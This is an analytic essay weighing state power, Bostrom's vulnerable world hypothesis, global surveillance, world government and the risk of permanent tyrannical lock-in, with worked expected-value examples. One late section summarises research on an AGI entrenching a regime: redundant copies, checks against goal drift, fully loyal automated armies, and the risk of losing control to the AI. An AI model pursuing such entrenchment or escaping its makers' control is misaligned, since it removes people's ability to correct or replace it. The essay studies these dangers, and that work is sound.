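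Their evidence consists mainly of historical cases, and it is hard to measure a society's strength without looking at whether it stayed free. Strong organizations also don't always defend liberty. Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017) that the Nazi Party recruited members faster in German towns with more clubs and associations. Still, the theory gives a useful warning that a level of state power safe in one country may be dangerous in another.

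### From whole regimes to the next step

People deciding whether to expand a police force need to know what a small increase in the state's capability would do. The difference between death rates in Stalin's Soviet Union and a stateless village doesn't show this, because those societies also differed in wealth, ideology, war and much else. Even a perfect count of everyone states have killed or saved would not settle whether the next expansion is worth making.

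Evidence from within one country is closer to what we need. The political scientist Yuri Zhukov compared 2.65 million Soviet arrest records with railway maps. Anderton and Brauer report that people who lived far from a station or a labour camp were more likely to receive a punishment other than deportation, such as prison or the loss of property. Railways made deportation cheaper, so the government deported more of the people who lived near them. The same railways could carry food to famine areas, but Stalin's government had few constraints on how it used them.

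Harff thinks a government's power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. Saudi Arabia is very authoritarian but has not carried out mass killings, while democratic Sri Lanka killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people when it used death squads against a rebellion in 1989–90. In her statistical study, when a state failed and other risk factors were present, genocide or political mass murder was three and a half times as likely under an autocracy as under a democracy.

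That ratio is a reasonable starting estimate of how much more likely an unconstrained government is to turn to mass killing in a severe crisis. The gap in expected deaths is probably larger, because the six deadliest episodes all happened under governments that voters and courts could not stop. If, for illustration, an unconstrained government's massacres were also ten times as deadly on average, its expected death toll would be 35 times as high. The estimate covers only a government's own people. Applied to foreigners as well, it would understate the risk from constrained governments, because democracies have killed many more foreigners than their own people.

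A constrained government can also lose its constraints, as Germany's did in 1933. If the expected harm is 1 from a government that stays constrained and 35 from an unconstrained one, a 10% chance that the constraints will fail makes the overall expected harm 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 35, or 4.4. About four fifths of that comes from the possibility of failure. Even a country with good courts therefore has to consider what a government that ignored them would do with a new power.

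The first increases in capability are much easier to justify in a state close to collapse. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, a forecast for 2025–26, ranks Myanmar, Chad and Sudan highest and China, a far more capable state, 27th. The forecast covers killings by governments and other armed groups, and ranks countries by how likely a new episode is, not by how many people it might kill. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* found that a lull in the killing lasts only where the state has enough capacity to maintain it. But the added capacity has to reach people who will use it for that purpose, which did not happen when Sudan's government armed the militias that became the Rapid Support Forces.

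## Could dangerous technology justify worldwide surveillance or a world government?

Governments committed the largest massacres of the twentieth century partly because hardly anyone else had the means. A technology that let a few private individuals kill millions would change that, and might justify protectors much stronger than any state today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

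Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal, and sooner or later people would have destroyed many cities.

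### The semi-anarchic default condition

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even by acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
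- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when they involve states' vital security interests.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than 50% lasting more than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and the Great Depression cut world output by 15% at most. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he thought a smaller catastrophe could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

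He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | Example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make at home | A few people who want destruction | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse to police |
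| 2a | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Powerful states that fear one another | Global governance |
| 2b | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Huge numbers of people who each do slight damage | Global governance, and closer policing if the damage is hard to see |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Researchers who think it is safe | Greater caution by everyone able to run it |

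Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a germ that killed billions, civilization would probably last only a few years.

Ordinary policing relies heavily on punishment, which doesn't deter people who are willing to die. A state facing a Type-1 vulnerability would therefore have to stop attackers before they acted. But better policing at home would not stop two governments from attacking each other. To prevent that, Bostrom suggests a global institution that orders all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, inspects those states, and perhaps keeps some weapons of its own in case one state cheats.

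Some dangers would require both remedies. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to watch its people. A global authority would have to force compliance from states whose citizens valued privacy too much to agree. Bostrom thinks the two remedies together could deal with most vulnerabilities. He adds that one superpower could, in theory, provide the global governance by becoming strong enough to impose its will on everyone else.

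### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very effective preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design that lets a guard see every prisoner. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station looks at the video and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of what else such a system could be used for.

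Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For today's population, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 illustrates an affordable price and is not an estimate of what the system would cost. Bostrom thinks the system could pay for itself at that price by nearly eliminating many crimes and reducing the cost of courts and prisons. This calculation covers only money and leaves out what people would lose if a government used the tags against its opponents.

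Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns. But a tag that can reveal someone building a bomb can also reveal someone planning a labour strike. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay whose author professes little confidence in its conclusions, argues that governments would gradually watch for more kinds of behaviour because each addition would cost little once the system existed. Its author also worries that people under constant observation would be less willing to try out unpopular ideas, even if the officers behaved perfectly, a danger Bostrom also recognizes.

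A less comprehensive system might hurt innocent people more directly. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, so imprisoning them all at this ratio would also imprison 800,000 innocent people. This would save far more people than it harmed if each plotter would otherwise destroy a city, but it might save nobody if the technology were less dangerous than the government thought.

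### Building the system early and keeping it on standby

Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a black ball appears before building a worldwide surveillance system, there might not be time. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have days or even hours to respond, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

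He therefore considers building the system in advance but keeping its use far below full capacity. He concedes that this could make oppression more likely and calls the result "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch the system on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that police could activate only with a warrant. The police might obey that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when a government panicked or wanted to do harm.

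Bostrom thinks safeguards could reduce this danger, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. He also argues that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one from being started in a crisis. He adds that the protection might be worth it even if the project raised that risk.

Whether building a careful system lowers the risk of tyranny depends on how likely a hasty one would otherwise be. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful system has a 5% chance of leading to tyranny over a century and a hasty one has a 20% chance. If the careful system always prevents the hasty one, building it lowers the risk only if the chance of a hasty system was above 25%. If it prevents only half of hasty systems, that chance has to be above 50%.

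The American president bypassed the country's surveillance court after the September 11 attacks, which is some reason to doubt that careful systems prevent hasty ones. But one country's experience is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

The hypothesis adds a reason to build stronger surveillance or a world government, and Bostrom thinks the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against. He says little about how hard either would be to create and almost nothing about their dangers, because he thinks people already know these well.

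### How many people want mass destruction?

An obvious objection is that very few people want to destroy civilization. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* distinguishes people who would kill on a huge scale to achieve some other goal from people who want destruction for its own sake. Governments can sometimes negotiate with the first group. The second group is much smaller and probably less competent. The essay adds that some people already want to cause terrible disasters and seem to have the means, yet such disasters have mostly not happened.

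Bostrom can reply that competence would matter much less if the technology were easy enough to use. The religious group Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and both failed to cause destruction on the scale he fears, partly because doing so was difficult. But his reply is convincing only if that difficulty will disappear.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias responding to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous. He had never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a trend in the damage small groups can do and found no strong one. Sandberg noted that AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons score about the same per dollar on a theoretical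 index of killing power, and that the heavier weapons require large support teams.

This evidence counts against claims that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable. It counts less against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a single invention could break a long trend. Data from the years before Szilard's walk would also have shown no trend towards homemade nuclear bombs. But nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a danger that does not appear in past data. Hanson warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases, since one can imagine equally extreme disasters caused by too much government. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of stronger governance as well as new benefits.

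In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests reducing the number of people who want destruction. Bostrom had already considered this and thought that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. If the number is as likely to be between one and ten as between ten and a hundred, and so on for each further factor of ten, then cutting the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 makes devastation only about 8% less likely, because most technologies that 8,000 people could use to devastate civilization would also be enough for 4,000.

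But that calculation measures only the chance of crossing Bostrom's threshold. If each attacker would destroy one city, halving their number could save thousands of cities even if civilization were still devastated. Reducing the number of attackers therefore lowers expected harm more than Bostrom's figure suggests.

Ćirković also warns that surveillance could create new enemies. If governments become more oppressive as they watch people more closely, some of their victims may come to want destruction, and governments may respond with more surveillance. He names this after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel isn't evidence of how common such people are, but even a few would matter if each could kill millions.

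### Steering technology instead of watching everyone

Defences might also improve as weapons do. For example, better disease monitoring and air filters could make an engineered germ less dangerous. Bostrom supports speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the defence exists before the attack becomes possible. He doubts this would always be enough, because some weapons, possibly including nuclear weapons, may be much easier to build than to defend against.

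Ćirković proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others before anyone develops them, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. This would require no surveillance of the public. He compares it to the work of a car mechanic, who knows which parts tend to fail and doesn't need to monitor all of them. But the map itself could spread dangerous ideas. Szilard faced the same problem when he wanted other physicists to stop publishing, because he couldn't explain the danger without spreading the idea. A less ambitious version, in which a few experts examine one field at a time, seems more practical.

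Bostrom also favours targeted measures. Biology laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who work with dangerous germs, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a machine for it. These measures give a few people limited powers over a few others, and a government that captured those powers would gain far less than one that captured the High-tech Panopticon. Bostrom recommends starting with such partial solutions but cautions that they cover only some of the possible black balls. They are the best place to begin for anyone unsure whether the hypothesis is true, because they address dangers that experts can already identify and add little to the danger of takeover.

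### A world government as a single point of failure

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the new rulers might never allow anyone to try a different system. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people could no longer escape a bad government by moving abroad, as they sometimes can today. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that competition with freer countries also helps undermine totalitarian states, so a totalitarian world government might last much longer than past totalitarian states.

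*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that if surveillance closed the ordinary routes to mass harm, anyone who wanted to cause it would try to get a job running the surveillance system. The paper favours several overlapping defences, so that one failure does not cause a disaster. A government could combine surveillance with other defences, but people who believed surveillance worked almost perfectly might stop paying for the others.

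World government might nevertheless prevent wars that separate governments cannot. Bostrom concedes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people. Surveillance that made governments even better at these things could increase the danger of war unless something else restrained them, as global governance is meant to do. But Bostrom also observes that states' ability to watch their own people is growing much faster than the world's ability to restrain states. If that continues, the world will have stronger police forces long before it has a working global authority, and the danger of war between states may rise in the meantime.

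### Deudney's alternative to a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes a way to restrain states without putting a government above them. In his view, people have to avoid both anarchy, in which nothing stops states from attacking one another, and hierarchy, in which nothing stops the ruler. Almost all early writers on nuclear weapons thought safety required a world state. They knew such a state might become a despotism and proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on.

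Deudney wants states to bind one another through successively deeper disarmament, instead of creating a world state and then trying to control it. His proposed union would forbid anyone to keep nuclear weapons ready for use. Its institutions would have almost no capacity for violence, and members could leave. States would count all the world's plutonium and enriched uranium, stop making more plutonium, and open their weapons laboratories to one another. Their leaders could face criminal charges for breaking the rules. Members might also explode a nuclear weapon together from time to time, with the responsible officials as close as was safe, so that nobody forgot what the weapons do.

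He answers the problem of cheating with a "recessed deterrent". States would dismantle their bombs but keep the ability to rebuild them at heavily protected sites, which other members would monitor. A state that secretly built a few bombs would know that the others could soon do the same. In a crisis, though, each side might rush to rebuild first, which could recreate the Type-2a danger. The plan would work best if the sites could survive an attack and rebuilding took long enough for diplomats to intervene.

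Deudney's historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861. *The Philadelphian system* (online 2009) describes it as an intermediate order between anarchy and hierarchy, which he calls "negarchy". The states kept much of their power and restrained one another within a common union. This order lasted for generations, but it ended in a civil war after some states tried to leave. It also shows that mutual restraint between governments does not by itself protect the people they govern, since many of the states enslaved people throughout the period.

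Campbell Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that Deudney's union would amount to a Pax Americana, a peace on terms set by the United States. He thinks only the United States could lead it, so Russia and China would refuse to join. He also argues that because nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, the union would need strong powers to find them, which would make it the kind of hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war could permanently end the danger of nuclear war. He takes the risk of tyranny seriously but thinks people should look for ways to prevent it within a world state.

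Craig's objection also applies to his own proposal. A government that refused to join a loose union because it feared American control would have even more reason to refuse a world state, unless it expected to share control of that state.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to testing these ideas in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Early that year, a group led by the US officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international agency that would inspect countries and regulate atomic energy. The United States would gradually hand over its atomic materials, facilities and knowledge to the agency. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

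President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch introduced it on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Baruch had made the plan much tougher. The United States would hand over nothing until a thorough inspection system was working, and no country could use its UN Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation.

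Stalin saw the proposed protector as a way for his main rival to control him. The Soviet Union already had a secret atomic project, and Stalin knew that the Americans knew about it, so Craig thinks that accepting the plan would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment it could not veto. The inspectors would also have come mostly from the West, and only the United States could have supplied the forces to invade a violator.

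The Americans had their own reason for distrust, because they had recently discovered Soviet spies in their atomic programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, said that even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating would not be enough. Each government wanted certainty about the other before it gave up its weapons or its chance to build them. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of 1946 and tested its first bomb in 1949.

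Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical plans for international control won broad support in this period, and so can do so, but that such support can be "tenuous and cynical". Craig similarly thinks Truman put forward Baruch's version mainly to avoid blame for the failure. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what two governments could achieve if both wanted an agreement, but better evidence of how hard it is to find two such governments, even just after a war that killed tens of millions of people.

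The Joint Chiefs' standard was too strict if the aim was to minimize net risk. A 1% chance of undetected cheating had to be weighed against the uncertain danger of an arms race. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that puts the chance of a nuclear war between the superpowers during the Cold War above 50%. He also cites President Kennedy's view that the Cuban missile crisis alone carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. Other scholars think the risk was always very low. But even a 5% risk would have been worse for the world than a 1% chance that one side secretly kept a few bombs. Each government, however, was weighing its own safety, and considered being the only side without bombs worse than an arms race that endangered everyone.

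Smaller agreements have done better. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that draws lessons for superintelligent AI, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed. The post suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. States later banned nuclear weapons from Antarctica and from orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union, still rivals, agreed to large cuts to their nuclear arsenals near the end of the Cold War, though Deudney warns that many of these gains have since unravelled.

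Cheating mattered less in those agreements. A state with thousands of warheads can tolerate the risk that a rival has hidden ten, but a state with none cannot. Mutual restraint therefore works best when one violation would do limited damage. It is least likely to work against a black ball that could kill billions in one use, and the case for a stronger protector is most persuasive there too.

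## How should a permanent loss of freedom be weighed against a catastrophe?

A protector able to stop a technology that could kill billions might also be able to stay in power indefinitely. Most of history's disasters and tyrannies ended, and the survivors rebuilt. Recovery is impossible after extinction, and it may also be impossible for a very long time if a protector entrenches its power.

Suppose that humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it and that life under tyranny is worth nothing. A 50-year tyranny then destroys 0.5% of the future's value, while a permanent one destroys all of it, or 200 times as much. For someone who cares only about the next century, the permanent tyranny is twice as bad. Reversibility therefore matters more to someone who gives more weight to people who will live much later.

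Lock-in doesn't have to be inescapable to do most of this damage. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a worldwide totalitarian regime could wipe out most of the future's expected value even if there were still a very small chance of a successful revolution.

### How much lock-in risk is acceptable?

Let a future in which people stay free have a value of 1, and let extinction have a value of 0. A locked-in world keeps a fraction f of the free future's value. Suppose a protector lowers the chance of extinction by Δ and raises the chance of lock-in by δ. The chance of a free future then changes by Δ − δ, so the expected value of the future changes by:

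(Δ − δ) × 1 + δ × f = Δ − (1 − f)δ

The protector is worth having when Δ is greater than (1 − f)δ. This is the net-risk condition again, with both harms measured as shares of the future's value.

The table shows how much added lock-in risk is acceptable if a protector cuts the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points. The last column is for a disaster that people recover from but that lowers the future's value by 5%. A negative f means the locked-in world is worse than extinction.

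| Value of a locked-in world (f) | Limit if the threat is extinction | Limit if the threat is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 0.2 points |
| 0 | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| −1 | 1 point | 0.05 points |

The limits for a recoverable disaster are 20 times lower. Humanity could probably recover from a disaster that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Preventing one would be very valuable, but would justify much less lock-in risk than preventing extinction.

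A protector at the 4-point limit lowers the chance of a free future by 2 points, and breaks even only because the locked-in world is worth half as much as a free one. For anyone who wants to maximize the chance that people stay free, the limit is 2 points, whatever f is.

### What is a locked-in world worth?

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarian rule might be worse than extinction, although such rule leaves most people alive. Even in Cambodia, 75% of the population survived three years of the Khmer Rouge. To illustrate how bad a permanent regime could be, he quotes the torturer in George Orwell's *1984*, who promises a world with no emotions except fear, rage, triumph and self-abasement.

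A lasting tyranny might also be less violent than past ones. Caplan thinks drugs or genetic engineering could make people so docile that their rulers would hardly need brutality. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects a dictator with very advanced technology would rule people the regime had designed to support it. Someone who thinks only happiness matters might put f close to 1 for such a world, while someone who thinks a good life has to be one's own might put it near 0.

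MacAskill also warns that the people most likely to become dictators of the world are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. The limit depends on the average f, which a few terrible possibilities can lower a lot. If f is equally likely to be 0.5 or −1, the average is −0.25 and the limit for an extinction threat is 1.6 points. That is well below 2.5, the midpoint between the limits for the two values taken separately.

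Extinction might not be worth exactly 0 either. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals didn't, another species would probably evolve and rebuild civilization. He also gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if nobody on Earth did. If these civilizations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems, and the limit with f = 0.5 would fall from 4 points to 1. These are guesses about events that may be hundreds of millions of years away, and they matter little to anyone who cares specifically about humans.

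### A small yearly risk adds up

Even a small annual risk of capture becomes large over centuries. If a protector has a 0.1% chance of capture each year, its chance of capture over n years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% over ten years, 10% over a century and 39% over 500 years.

Suppose that capture always leads to lock-in, that f is 0.5, and that the protector removes a 2% chance of extinction from a threat that lasts 20 years. If the protector disbands when the threat ends, it adds about 2 points of lock-in risk, which lowers the future's value by 1 point and leaves a net gain of about 1 point. If it stays for 500 years, the lock-in risk lowers the future's value by almost 20 points. The protector has still prevented only one threat, so the net loss is nearly 18 points.

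The case for creating this protector justifies only its first 20 years. Keeping it longer needs a separate justification, such as another threat it would guard against. With these numbers, it would have to keep reducing the chance of extinction by at least 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1 in 2,000. If the original threat were the only reason for a protector meant to last 500 years, its yearly chance of capture would have to be below about 1 in 12,000. Nobody could verify a figure that low, since no institution of this kind has ever existed.

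The yearly risk will probably change over time. It might fall as courts and customs develop around the protector, or rise once the people who remember why they limited it have died. A founder who promises that the protector is safe can usually vouch for only the first few decades.

### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan thinks the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it in war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so he would probably have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars.

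In the Soviet Union and China, the problem was succession. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Nikita Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers and denounced his crimes, which demoralized loyal Communists, and Mikhail Gorbachev later lost control of his own reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Caplan argues that these systems ended because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve them. He rejects the idea that the systems had become unworkable, since they were most secure when they were starving millions of people.

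Those leaders knew that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to have seen it for themselves. A regime could cut off contact to keep its future leaders from making such comparisons. But it would then stop learning from the rest of the world, and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could easily overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no neighbours to envy or fear, so it could stagnate without the risk of being overthrown from outside.

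Caplan therefore worries less about better surveillance than about anything that solves the problem of succession. Ordinary police terror was enough to control the public, but hidden sceptics inside the party were the real threat to the regime. A future regime might find such sceptics with brain scans or genetic tests. Drugs that stopped ageing could remove the succession problem altogether by keeping the same leader in power.

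The evidence for this account is thin. Caplan admits that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they count as roughly one case. North Korea passed power from father to son in 1994 and 2011 without any of these technologies, despite bordering a much richer and freer country. That weakens the claim that comparison with free neighbours brings such regimes down, but strengthens the wider worry that they can last.

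In "The Totalitarian Threat", Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one.

On these figures, uniting the world adds about 25 points of lock-in risk. To be worth it, unification would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 12 points if f = 0.5, and by almost 50 points if f = −1. Unification by itself may add less than 25 points of lock-in risk, since a war of conquest could both unite the world and put a tyrant in charge. Caplan offers the numbers as guesses, to make the disagreement clearer.

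The estimates are for a regime that lasts at least a thousand years, not necessarily forever. If it lasted exactly a thousand years in a future of 100,000 years, and life under it was worth nothing, it would destroy only 1% of the future's value. Unification would then have to lower the chance of extinction by only 0.25 percentage points. But about forty generations would still suffer under the regime, and the calculation assumes that it would eventually end.

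### How AI could make a regime last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill summarizes, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how a government that dominated the world could prevent its rule from ending. It could build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person, and give it the goal of enforcing a particular constitution. The government could then put the AGI in control of the police and army. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all.

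As the working AGIs learned from experience, their goals might drift. The government could guard against this by periodically loading the original copy and having it inspect the others. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

This would solve Caplan's problem of succession, because the enforcer would never have to hand over to anyone with different views. It would also remove a check on rulers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might abandon them, but an automated army could be completely loyal. Didius Julianus could not have bought such a guard and would have needed to capture whoever controlled its instructions, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn insiders or hackers might do.

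The method depends on giving an AGI exactly the goals its makers intend and keeping them fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that researchers had no widely agreed solution to that problem. A government that tried this too early might lock in goals that nobody had chosen, or lose control to the AI. The method could also preserve something good, such as a treaty against biological weapons. But if the treaty contained a mistake, its enforcers might keep applying it even after every country regretted it.

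A regime might not need perfect technology at the start to become permanent, so the decisive moment could come long before anyone is able to build a permanent regime. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they had a 10% chance of losing power in each of these doubling periods, they would have a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years, compared with almost no chance if they faced the same 10% risk every decade.

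This is the weakest step in the argument, because past dictators also used their time in power to strengthen their hold on it, and most of them still fell. MacAskill replies that death, new inventions and foreign rivals caused much of the change in the past, and that all three might stop. This is a prediction about technology that does not exist yet, but the harm would be so large that even a modest chance that he is right would matter.

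### Could a united world end the danger?

The opposing view is that division makes the world more dangerous. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that humanity is living through a period of unusually high extinction risk, which global institutions could end. Their "world system of governance" could range from a close union of independent states to a single world state, as long as it settled disputes, made war between states much less likely and helped countries cooperate.

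They think it would reduce the risk of extinction in three ways. It would prevent wars between great powers, which are the only wars likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone. It would also end the arms races that make governments careless. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Finally, it would help with problems that no country can solve alone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded protective equipment, and some spread false information about foreign vaccines.

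The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that uniting the world under one government would help enough. The United States already has reason to protect the 4% of humanity who live there, so a world government's reason to protect everyone would be only about 20 times stronger. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit would come from removing the rivalry between states, not from making leaders care more. Their reply is good for nuclear war and arms races but weaker for a germ that one person could make, because it would be just as easy to release in a united world.

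Their argument works only if world government lasts, because otherwise the danger would return. They therefore count stability as a merit, and cite theorists who expect a world government to be stable. But they consider only the risk of extinction. If the government became tyrannical, its stability would be a disaster, which is why Caplan fears world government.

The formula for lock-in shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed that high every century, the cumulative risk over a thousand years would be 84%. The table is based on a world that unites after two centuries, and it treats Ord's figure as extinction risk alone. The other risks in the table are invented. The last column uses Caplan's 25 points to show how bad a locked-in world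 could be before unification stopped being worth it.

| Extinction risk per century before unification | Risk per century after it | Fall in extinction risk over 1,000 years | Worth it if f is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 53 points | −1.1 |
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 12 | 18 points | 0.26 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 8 points | 0.70 |

If Ord is right and unification nearly eliminates the risk, unification is worth having even if a locked-in world would be as much worse than extinction as a free future would be better. If the risk is 1% per century, unification is worth it only if a locked-in world would keep most of the value of a free future. People who agree about how bad tyranny would be may therefore still disagree about world government because they disagree about how likely extinction is without one.

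The 25 points also may not apply to every kind of union. Caplan's argument is about a world with no independent countries left for comparison. A looser union like Deudney's, which members could leave, would keep much of the protection that independent countries provide, though it might also do less to prevent war. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's separate countries do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become. He thought it very unlikely that one country could use a technological breakthrough to conquer the world, because rivals would soon copy it. MacAskill disagrees, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

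Some theorists think unification is inevitable. Jebari and Adler cite the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years because people will keep struggling for equal recognition until a world state guarantees it. If he is right, refusing to unite now would not avoid the risk of lock-in, and it would be more useful to ask what kind of world government to prepare for. But John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, thinks that states will not give up their independence peacefully and that the oceans make it too hard for any of them to conquer the rest.

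### When is it safer to wait?

People who are unsure about a permanent decision often prefer to put it off. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that it can be worth paying for flexibility when more information is on the way. For example, an investor might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine now, in case mining becomes cheaper.

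Option value seems to favour waiting before creating a powerful protector, since people can build one later but may be unable to remove it. But waiting can also be irreversible, because nobody can build a protector after extinction. Similarly, Sunstein describes climate change as a case for "act, then learn", as greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries and a delay may be impossible to undo. His earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* warns that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem, as they are here.

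In an invented example, a threat has an even chance of being real, and if it is real, it carries a 4% risk of extinction that a protector would remove. Building the protector now therefore prevents an average loss of 2% of the future's value. It also adds 3 percentage points of lock-in risk. If lock-in would destroy half of the future's value (f = 0.5), that added risk means an average loss of 1.5%, which leaves a net gain of 0.5%.

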